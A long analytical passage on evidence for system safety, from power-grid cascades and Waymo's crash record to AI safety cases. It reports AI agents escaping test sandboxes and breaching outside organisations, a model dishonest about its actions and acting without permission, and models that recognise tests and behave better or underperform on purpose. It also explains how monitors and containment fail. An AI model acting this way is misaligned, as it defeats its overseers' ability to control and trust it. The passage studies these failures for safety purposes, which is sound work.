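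More detailed models also have critical points. In *Critical points and transitions in an electric power transmission model*, Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2002) simulated a network with 12 generators and 370 groups of customers and steadily raised demand. When demand reached the total generating capacity, the model began to cut off customers, but only as many as necessary. At 1.45 times that capacity, several lines reached their limits together and failed, and many more customers lost power. Above this point, small changes in demand produced erratic changes in which lines failed.

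The figure of 1.45 does not apply to real grids, because Carreras and colleagues gave the lines limits that most would reach at the same demand. They expected a less regular network to have several smaller transitions. But Dobson, Chen and colleagues (2002) used three different models in *Examining Criticality of Blackouts in Power System Models with Cascading Events* to study a critical loading at which the average size of blackouts increases sharply.

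These grid simulations leave out a lot. The one Carreras and colleagues used ignores voltage changes, so it could not have reproduced the Iberian blackout, which resulted from excessive voltage.

### Why operators run systems close to the threshold

Dobson and colleagues argue that economic pressure pushes operators towards the critical point, the load above which the danger rises sharply. When a grid has few blackouts, its owners see little reason to build more lines, while demand keeps growing. After a large blackout they strengthen the grid, and the cycle repeats. In a simulation of this cycle, the grid settled close to its critical point.

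Blackout records from several countries fit this idea. In some of the North American data, blackouts above a given size are about ten times as frequent as blackouts above ten times that size. With this pattern, blackouts that disconnect between 1,000 and 10,000 megawatts interrupt about as much power in total as those that disconnect between 100 and 1,000. If failures were independent, very large blackouts would be so rare that planners could ignore them.

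The evidence for the theory is indirect, since other processes could produce a similar pattern. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) note in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* that more recent studies found a different pattern, in which a cascade either stops almost at once or takes down a large part of the grid. In their simulations, the result depended on how much overload the lines could tolerate and on the rules for which overloaded lines failed first.

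A good service record can make a system more dangerous, because operators who see few failures may let the load rise. Dobson and colleagues found that upgrading a power grid can reduce the number of blackouts at first but eventually make large ones more frequent. Someone who counted only blackouts would at first conclude that the grid had become safer.

Operators could measure how close a system is to the threshold before a major failure occurs. Power lines often disconnect without customers losing power, so a grid operator can count how many further disconnections each one causes. A rise in the average from 0.5 to 0.8 would be a clear warning, even in a year with no blackouts. Dobson and colleagues suggest monitoring this average, though they say researchers still need to confirm that such simple models match real cascades. For a computer service, spare capacity and the share of requests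 that are retries could provide a similar warning.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stopped many of Waymo's driverless taxis. Many traffic lights went dark. The cut affected up to 130,000 electricity customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing. During a large power cut, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. So many cars requested checks at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the traffic jams. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

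An example with invented numbers shows how a cautious rule can have this effect. Suppose 1,000 cars each request a check once every 100 minutes, which makes ten requests a minute, and the staff can handle 50. If the rule makes every car request a check every five minutes during a power cut, demand rises to 200 a minute, four times what the staff can handle. If the power cut affected only 100 of the cars, demand would be 29 a minute, and the rule would work well.

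The power cut affected all the cars in the area at once, just as the flood at Fukushima stopped several generators. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver by then, but those miles cannot have included many large power cuts in a city where it ran so many cars. Testing one car at a dark junction would not have revealed the backlog either.

Other accounts suggest the shortage of human help was not the only problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks and discusses the danger of cars losing contact with remote staff. Waymo's explanation does not mention this. An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that some stopped cars were blocking others. The staff might therefore have had to move certain cars first, which would be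 hard if their system treated each car separately.

Waymo paused its service, directed cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in groups. It is also giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of human checks, but Waymo had thought those checks prudent, so it will need evidence that the cars cross safely without the ones it removes.

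### What overload tests can find

An operator can look for a threshold by deliberately increasing the load. Huang and colleagues describe such a test at Twitter, on an important service that had run for several years and was regularly stress-tested. During a busy day, engineers raised the service's load to a peak. Requests began to queue and filled the computers' memory. The software then spent more time clearing memory and less time answering requests, which made the queue longer.

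The engineers reduced the load after 83 minutes and again after 106. More and more requests failed even after the load had returned to its earlier level, and the service recovered only when they restarted it. The test revealed a serious weakness while engineers were watching, but it also caused the kind of failure it was meant to detect.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the system coped with one pattern of load, for one period, with whatever disturbances happened to occur. This may cover very little. In the database experiment, one more second of disturbance changed the result. A better test raises the load, adds a disturbance such as a brief stall, and checks whether the system recovers without help once the disturbance is removed. AWS's planned tests of recovery are closer to this kind of test.

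It is also harder to know which load to raise when testing software. The load on a server depends on how many requests arrive, how large they are, how much work each one needs and how many are retries. A server might cope with twice the usual number of requests but fail if each request is twice the usual size. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that stress in software is hard, and sometimes impossible, to define. They wrote that nobody clearly understood how even a familiar measure, such as the load on an operating system, affected a computer's behaviour. They therefore saw stress testing mainly as a way to find faults, not to measure reliability.

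Their warning still applies to an overall failure rate, but engineers now understand some kinds of overload much better. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and programs that imitate a service to predict when the service is vulnerable, and demonstrates the method on a simple example. Engineers can use such predictions to choose which overloads to test, but the predictions cover only the feedback loops in the model.

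### What load limits can prevent

An operator can keep the load below the threshold without knowing exactly where it is. Suppose the server with a capacity of 100 requests a second accepts at most 90 and immediately refuses the rest. If demand rises to 120, the server refuses 30 requests a second but still answers the other 90 in about a tenth of a second each. Without the limit, the queue would grow until almost every request timed out. The operator can also limit retries. If retries can add at most 10% to the load, the safe level rises from 50 requests a second to about 91 (100 / 1.1).

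A load limit also makes the service record more useful. If a server has worked well for years at up to 60 requests a second, and a limit keeps it at or below that rate, its future load will stay within the range that the record covers. The operator can raise the limit in steps and watch response times and retries at each step, as in a staged release.

A fixed limit does not prevent overload if capacity falls below it. If half the computers behind a service fail and capacity drops to 50 requests a second, a limit of 90 is far too high. AWS plans to base one of its limits on the length of the queue instead, which grows when demand rises or capacity falls. The limiting mechanism must also keep working during an overload, so it has to be simple and use little computing power.

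Refusing work leaves some users without service, and some systems cannot do it. A website can ask users to try again later, and a grid operator can disconnect some customers to protect the rest, but a reactor's shutdown system must respond to every demand. Such a system needs enough capacity for the worst case its designers can justify, and its work must not increase during an emergency. For example, a program that reads every sensor at a fixed rate does the same work whether one alarm is active or a hundred.

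A limit must also apply to the right quantity. Limiting the number of people walking at once would have prevented the Millennium Bridge from swaying, but a weight limit would not have, because the crowd weighed far less than the bridge could carry. Design codes did not yet cover this effect.

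## Safety cases and pre-release tests for advanced AI

Design codes for bridges and airliners record what engineers have learned over decades. Developers of advanced AI have few such codes, so they have borrowed the safety case from older industries and combined it with tests they run before releasing a model.

These models learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Developers first train a model to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. An agent is a model that can also act, for example by running programs or using websites.

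### What developers offer

Capability tests measure what harm a model could do, either acting on its own or misused by someone. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In August 2026 OpenAI decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks and paused much of the work on it until that work met stricter security rules.

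Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance whether it tells users truthfully what it has done. Developers also run the model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and use other programs to monitor its actions, as safeguards in case it does not behave as intended.

A safety case uses test results and safeguards to argue that a model is safe. The developer can argue that the model cannot cause a certain harm, that the safeguards would prevent that harm, or that the model is aligned well enough not to attempt it.

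OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives guidelines for safety cases but does not present a finished case. The company wants structured safety documents before anyone continues a reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

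According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines ask developers to check training tasks for loopholes that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and keep unalterable records of agents' actions. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer who followed them all would still need a separate argument for releasing the model.

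### One published case

Google DeepMind published a more complete argument in 2025. It concerned scheming, or secretly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. The company's researchers argued that a model needs both stealth (the ability to get around oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to reason about itself and its surroundings) to scheme successfully. They ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and found no worrying level of either in the models of the time.

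| Claim | Support | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A model needs both abilities to cause severe harm by scheming | Reasoning about what a scheming model would have to do | Harm could come about in a way nobody considered |
| The models lack these abilities | Poor results on 16 tests | The tests may be harder than the real task, or a model may have done badly on purpose |
| Google's staff and systems would stop a clumsy attempt | Google's oversight of its own use | The oversight may be weaker than assumed |

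A model that does badly on purpose must have some situational awareness, which is one of the abilities in question. The test scores alone therefore cannot show that the model tried its best. The argument also holds only while models keep failing the tests. When one passes, its developer must rely on safeguards or alignment instead.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined whether a customer could use this case. They invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. The company wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the company's safety experts and decision makers.

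The Google DeepMind case was little help to RobotCorp because it covered use inside Google and relied on assumptions about oversight that applied only there. Barrett and colleagues also interpreted its threshold for severe harm as more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty AI-written code below $10 million. A model could therefore do $500 million of damage at RobotCorp without contradicting the case.

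The team could not make a convincing case for RobotCorp's original intended use, so it limited the AI to writing product code and added controls to how the company develops and checks its software. It also changed the decision RobotCorp faced, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for better controls and more evidence before deploying it. When the team compared its case with official advice on disloyal employees, it noticed that it had not considered whether the AI might influence RobotCorp's staff.

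RobotCorp is imaginary, and the team had little evidence that its new controls would work. Barrett and colleagues were also testing their own method. The exercise shows that writing a safety case can expose gaps and change a decision, but not that it makes a real system safer.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the AI industry's use of safety cases from the viewpoint of traditional safety engineering. Advocates of AI safety cases point to the long use of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this history supports AI safety cases only if developers adopt the methods those industries used.

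Their main complaint is that many AI developers start a safety case only once the model is finished, then argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. In the older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until the system leaves service. An aircraft maker could not rely on tests alone. Its case rests largely on design decisions that made a crash less likely, with test flights as one part of the evidence.

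They also find evidence given in place of argument. In one published outline, the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no explanation of why those results support it, so a reader cannot tell what would make the claim false. If the explanation were that people with the model did no better at these attacks than people without it, and that real attackers would have no better tools than the people tested, a reviewer could ask whether attackers might in fact have better tools.

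Another problem is deciding what counts as a hazard. Some AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected harm reaches that level. Traditional engineers would first list the goal as a hazard, then estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

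A safety case written only to justify a release can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision someone has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised AI safety cases on related grounds and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues think a proper safety case would involve collecting evidence throughout development.

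The criticism of timing is persuasive, and OpenAI's later guidelines partly address it because they apply during training. But Feakins and colleagues do not offer a way to calculate a failure rate. They accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work for advanced AI, and that formal proof will probably be difficult for such complex models. Better-organised safety cases would make the reasoning easier to check, but the largest uncertainties would remain.

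### Why AI is harder to analyse

An engineer can write the main requirement for a reactor's shutdown system in a sentence, such as "stop the plant when the pressure exceeds this limit". Nobody has an equally exact rule for an AI agent that should do what a user wants without exceeding its permissions. Testers can check thousands of examples, but someone has to judge each one, and people may disagree about whether the agent went too far. If another AI model does the judging, it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

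The possible inputs are also far more varied than those of earlier software. A model that recognises 50,000 different pieces of text can receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different messages that are 100 pieces long. Testers of earlier software could try every combination of a few conditions, but nobody has the complete list of conditions needed to do this for ordinary language.

Because an AI model learns its behaviour, engineers usually cannot trace a mistake to a line of code. A failure-modes study is also difficult, because a model's internal parts do not have separate, known jobs as a valve or a relay does. Engineers usually correct a model by training it further, which can change its behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI says its safety cases cannot yet match those of older industries, partly because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

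### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a steel beam, may detect signs of a test, such as an unusually convenient opportunity to cheat, and behave better than it would in real use.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study in which they trained two OpenAI models to consider a set of rules against covert actions before acting. A model acts covertly if, for example, it hides that it broke a rule or does badly on purpose. They then tested the models in more than 180 situations. The rate of covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

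This result is harder to interpret because the models often wrote in their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, that the situation might be a test. The models took fewer covert actions when the researchers made them more aware of being tested, and more when the researchers made them less aware. In one experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%.

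A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share a of them. If testers see misbehaviour at a rate m, the rate when the model does not suspect a test is

m / (1 − a).

| Share of tests the model recognises | Observed misbehaviour | Misbehaviour when it suspects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 0.4% | about 0.5% |
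| 90% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 40% |

At 20.6%, the distortion is small. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written reasoning does not give a reliable value for a. More tests of the same kind would measure m more precisely but would not help with a. Feakins and colleagues cite the reduction in scheming from over 10% to under 1% as an example of reducing a risk to a level the developer can accept. The remaining risk in real use could be much higher than it appears from the tests.

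In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels of recognition that would block further progress. It also advises against showing a model's reasoning to the automated graders that score its work. If graders punished suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to leave it out while behaving the same way.

### Tests that reached real systems

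During tests in 2026, several models gained access to outside systems that their developers had meant to keep out of reach. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The first false assumption was that the sandbox would contain the agents. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. The company had also assumed that the agents were isolated from one another. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

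OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused on the work it considered riskiest, mainly training runs and use by its own staff, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models above a certain capability. Staff who receive a top-priority alert should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

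OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what kind of attack to look for, so the test does not show that the system would catch a different kind.

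A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a gap in the network settings. This time, the false assumption was that the network controls left no way out. A month earlier, OpenAI had described new controls designed to stop one compromised program from reaching the internet by itself. But the monitoring worked. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member began to review it three minutes later.

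OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The company has also built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. By November, it had concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that dated back to April. The assumption that the tests would not affect real organisations was false because the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic halted its outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

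These incidents show that a test set-up needs its own safety analysis when the system under test can act on its surroundings. Like accident reports, they do not give a failure rate.

They also show the value of having several safeguards, since monitoring caught the September escape after the network controls failed. But the safeguards, like the two channels of a shutdown system, may not fail independently.

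A more capable model could defeat several safeguards at once, since it may be better both at finding gaps and at hiding what it is doing. OpenAI says that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. If those models resemble the ones they guard against, they may share the same blind spots.

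### A release that tests stopped

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results in internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was more often dishonest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

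The cancellation shows that alignment tests can find serious faults and that a developer will sometimes act on them. The decision was easier for OpenAI because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and remained available. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business.

A failed test is often more informative than a passed one. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that a model is safe. A safe model has a 95% chance of passing the tests, while an unsafe one has a 50% chance because it recognises some of them and behaves safely during those. A failure would lower the developer's confidence to about 29%, but a pass would raise it only to about 88%. These numbers are invented, but a pass is weaker evidence of safety whenever an unsafe model can recognise tests in this way.

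OpenAI hopes to train the same underlying model further and release later versions. That is reasonable, but repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing, and a developer tests five unsafe versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

The developer can reduce this problem by keeping some tests out of training and reporting how many versions failed before one passed.

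### Why developers and institutes use safety cases anyway

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues for safety cases on the basic ground that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. A list of test scores does not explain this. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

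Writing out the argument also gives critics something specific to challenge. Safety engineers call anything that would undermine a claim in a safety case a "defeater". In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, which unexpected turbulence higher up could undermine. They reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers often record defeaters poorly. They propose a standard card for each defeater that would state who raised the doubt, how engineers answered it and what new evidence should make them reconsider it.

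Such cards might have helped at Fukushima, where the owner's engineers had calculated the height of a dangerous wave but the accepted safety claims did not change. However, a card can only record doubts that someone has raised. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in only two case studies, neither involving a language model.

Safety cases can make particular people responsible for a decision. OpenAI's guidelines would let the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist each veto a training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The senior managers in charge of the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to look for problems early, though it might also tempt them to understate how serious an incident was.

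Thezvi thinks that following all the guidelines would be a great improvement but not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that the method relies on listing risks. He would also count attempted misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. This is like logging each channel of a shutdown system, because a record of only successful breaches would omit most of the warnings.

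By December 2026, OpenAI was proposing a common standard under which every company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models exceeded a set level of capability. It suggested basing the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such figures are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements in reasoning. OpenAI has not settled how anyone would enforce the standard.

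Outside assessors may be able to check some of the claims sooner. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, to complement its own safety cases. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes, six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions:

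- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

A clean record from internal use is no evidence about attempts that monitors would miss, so the claim about internal use depends on the claim about reasoning. The claim about demanding tests depends on whether the models recognised them as tests.

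Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says the agreements do not give assessors the same access as employees, which Altman had promised.

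## What a record of use shows about an AI system

An AI model may behave better in a test than in real use, so developers also need to know how it behaves in service. Driverless cars have the best-documented service record of any AI system. US rules require their operators to report crashes to the government, and police keep roughly comparable records for human drivers.

### How far driverless cars have to drive

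Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If F is the probability of a death in any one mile, the probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be so large that a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

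(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

"Driving to Safety," by Kalra and Paddock, applies the rule of three to miles driven. If self-driving cars travel n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that their death rate is below about 3/n per mile. To show with that confidence that their rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If two people died along the way, the same claim would take about 580 million miles.

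| What the record should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million |

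The second row calls for so much driving because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths, and safer cars must drive further before that many occur.

Strong prior confidence in the cars' safety can cut the first distance to 69 million miles. But in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) found that the distance rises to 476 million miles if the assessor is only 10% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers.

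Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before it opened a service. They suggested pilot studies under rules that would change as evidence came in. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Google's project became Waymo, which has since collected a much longer record by carrying passengers.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers' crashes

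By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas. The company compares its crashes on ordinary streets with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
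| Any reported injury | about 180 | about 1,020 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 440 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |

The peer-reviewed studies cover shorter distances. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A second study covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo says this study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

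Waymo's own researchers wrote both studies, but they used crash reports that the government publishes, and Waymo releases its mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, it reported reductions of 68% for all crashes in the study and 81% for those with injuries.

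Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars.

These comparisons depend on how researchers estimate the crash rate of human drivers. Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

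Counting crashes for human drivers but crash involvements for driverless cars could bias the result against driverless cars. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That makes one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100 miles. A driverless car that hits somebody after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, but comparing it with the figure of one crash in 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous.

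The percentages also depend on how often local human drivers crash. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reduction is 90% in one city and 65% in the other. The average of 82% is therefore a poor forecast for a new city. The human figures include crashes by drunk drivers, and Waymo knows of no public data for a similar comparison with taxi drivers.

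### Strong evidence on injuries, weak evidence on deaths

The record now supports the claim that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate. Even their low number of serious crashes, three compared with the 58 expected of human drivers, is hard to explain by luck. A count of three is statistically compatible with a true average of up to about nine, which is still 85% below 58.

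The evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta because its cars had none in 8.6 million miles there. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had only about two on average, and would have had none about 15% of the time.

Waymo does not claim to have reduced deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistical finding. Their total is very close to 275 million miles, but that distance would be enough only if no one had died. At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In both crashes another vehicle ran into the Waymo car, but the deaths still count in the comparison because the figures for human drivers also include deaths regardless of fault. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, and the difference between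 two and three is too small to show that either is safer.

Fewer serious crashes probably mean fewer deaths, but only if a serious crash is about as likely to be fatal with a driverless car as with a human driver. Waymo has also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused all of these crashes, so the simulation could not reveal a kind of fatal crash that only software would cause.

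### What a software update does to the record

Waymo pools the miles driven under all its software releases because separating them by release would leave too few crashes in each group for firm conclusions. But an update can change how safe the cars are. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, thinks it "seems crazy" to treat an upgraded car as if it had no experience, but asks how much the old experience proves. The answer depends on how well the assessor can defend the belief that the update did no harm, as it does whenever a changed system gets partial credit for its earlier record.

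In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, one participant agrees with the engineer Phil Koopman that the assumption that nothing changed is normally wrong. He still finds it useful as a check. If a record is too short to support a claim even under this assumption, the claim is certainly too strong.

Waymo's school bus recall shows that a fault can appear in a fleet with a good record. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, says that Waymo's cars could stop for such a bus and then drive on before the lights went off. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release.

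Austin's school district documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars passing school buses. Five happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The NTSB is also investigating incidents in Austin in January 2026, a month after Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. A car that passes a school bus without hitting a child does not appear in crash statistics, so an assessor who looked only at those would have missed the fault.

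A combined record can also hide a sudden increase in crashes. Waymo's fleet drove roughly four million miles a week in the spring of 2026. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, the rate for the whole record would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.68 per million miles after a week. But if Waymo counted the new release separately, it would find about 21 injury crashes after four weeks instead of the usual 11, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A company with a large fleet can therefore gather new evidence about injuries within weeks of an update, although evidence about deaths takes years.

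Extending the service to new roads creates a similar problem, because even millions of miles on city streets cannot reveal a fault that appears only on freeways. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. In July 2026, Waymo recalled software that could drive its cars at speed into freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

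Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes an earlier freeway accident. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not approved for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver who tried to pass it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police statistics also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. This makes the comparison fair, but it can omit harm that a stopped car causes to others, including any harm from the traffic jams during San Francisco's power cut.

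Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo car from behind in 48 of them. It concluded that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious. This is evidence about the kind of failure to expect, which a crash rate alone does not provide.

### Ten million sessions with a language model

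Language models have no record of this quality. The police do not count the models' failures, and the harm may come after a conversation ends, for example when a user follows bad medical advice. A developer can still measure exposure by counting sessions, meaning single conversations or tasks.

Suppose a model completes 10 million sessions without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10 million. That sounds very safe, but over a billion sessions it would still allow

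1,000,000,000 × 3 / 10,000,000 = 300

serious failures. Popular models reach such numbers quickly. In mid-2025, users were sending ChatGPT more than two billion messages a day.

If the developer's monitors noticed only one serious failure in ten, the limit would be 3,000 failures instead of 300. Some failures also spread from one user to another. When someone finds wording that gets past a model's safeguards, thousands of people can copy it the next day, so sessions before the discovery are a poor guide to later ones.

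### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A developer can learn more from a small sample by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

Researchers take a sample of queries and estimate, for each one, the probability that the model will show a particular harmful behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so they can calculate the chance of a specific answer, even if it is one in a million, without asking the question a million times. For behaviours that can take many forms, they ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the behaviour occurs.

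Most queries have a negligible chance of producing the behaviour, so the main danger comes from the few with the highest probabilities. As the sample of queries grows, the highest probability in it rises in a regular pattern known from the statistics of extreme events. In the simplest case, each tenfold increase in queries divides the logarithm of that probability by the same factor. The table gives an invented example in which the factor is two.

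| Number of queries | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or one in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³, or one in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁰·⁷⁵, or about 18% | Forecast |

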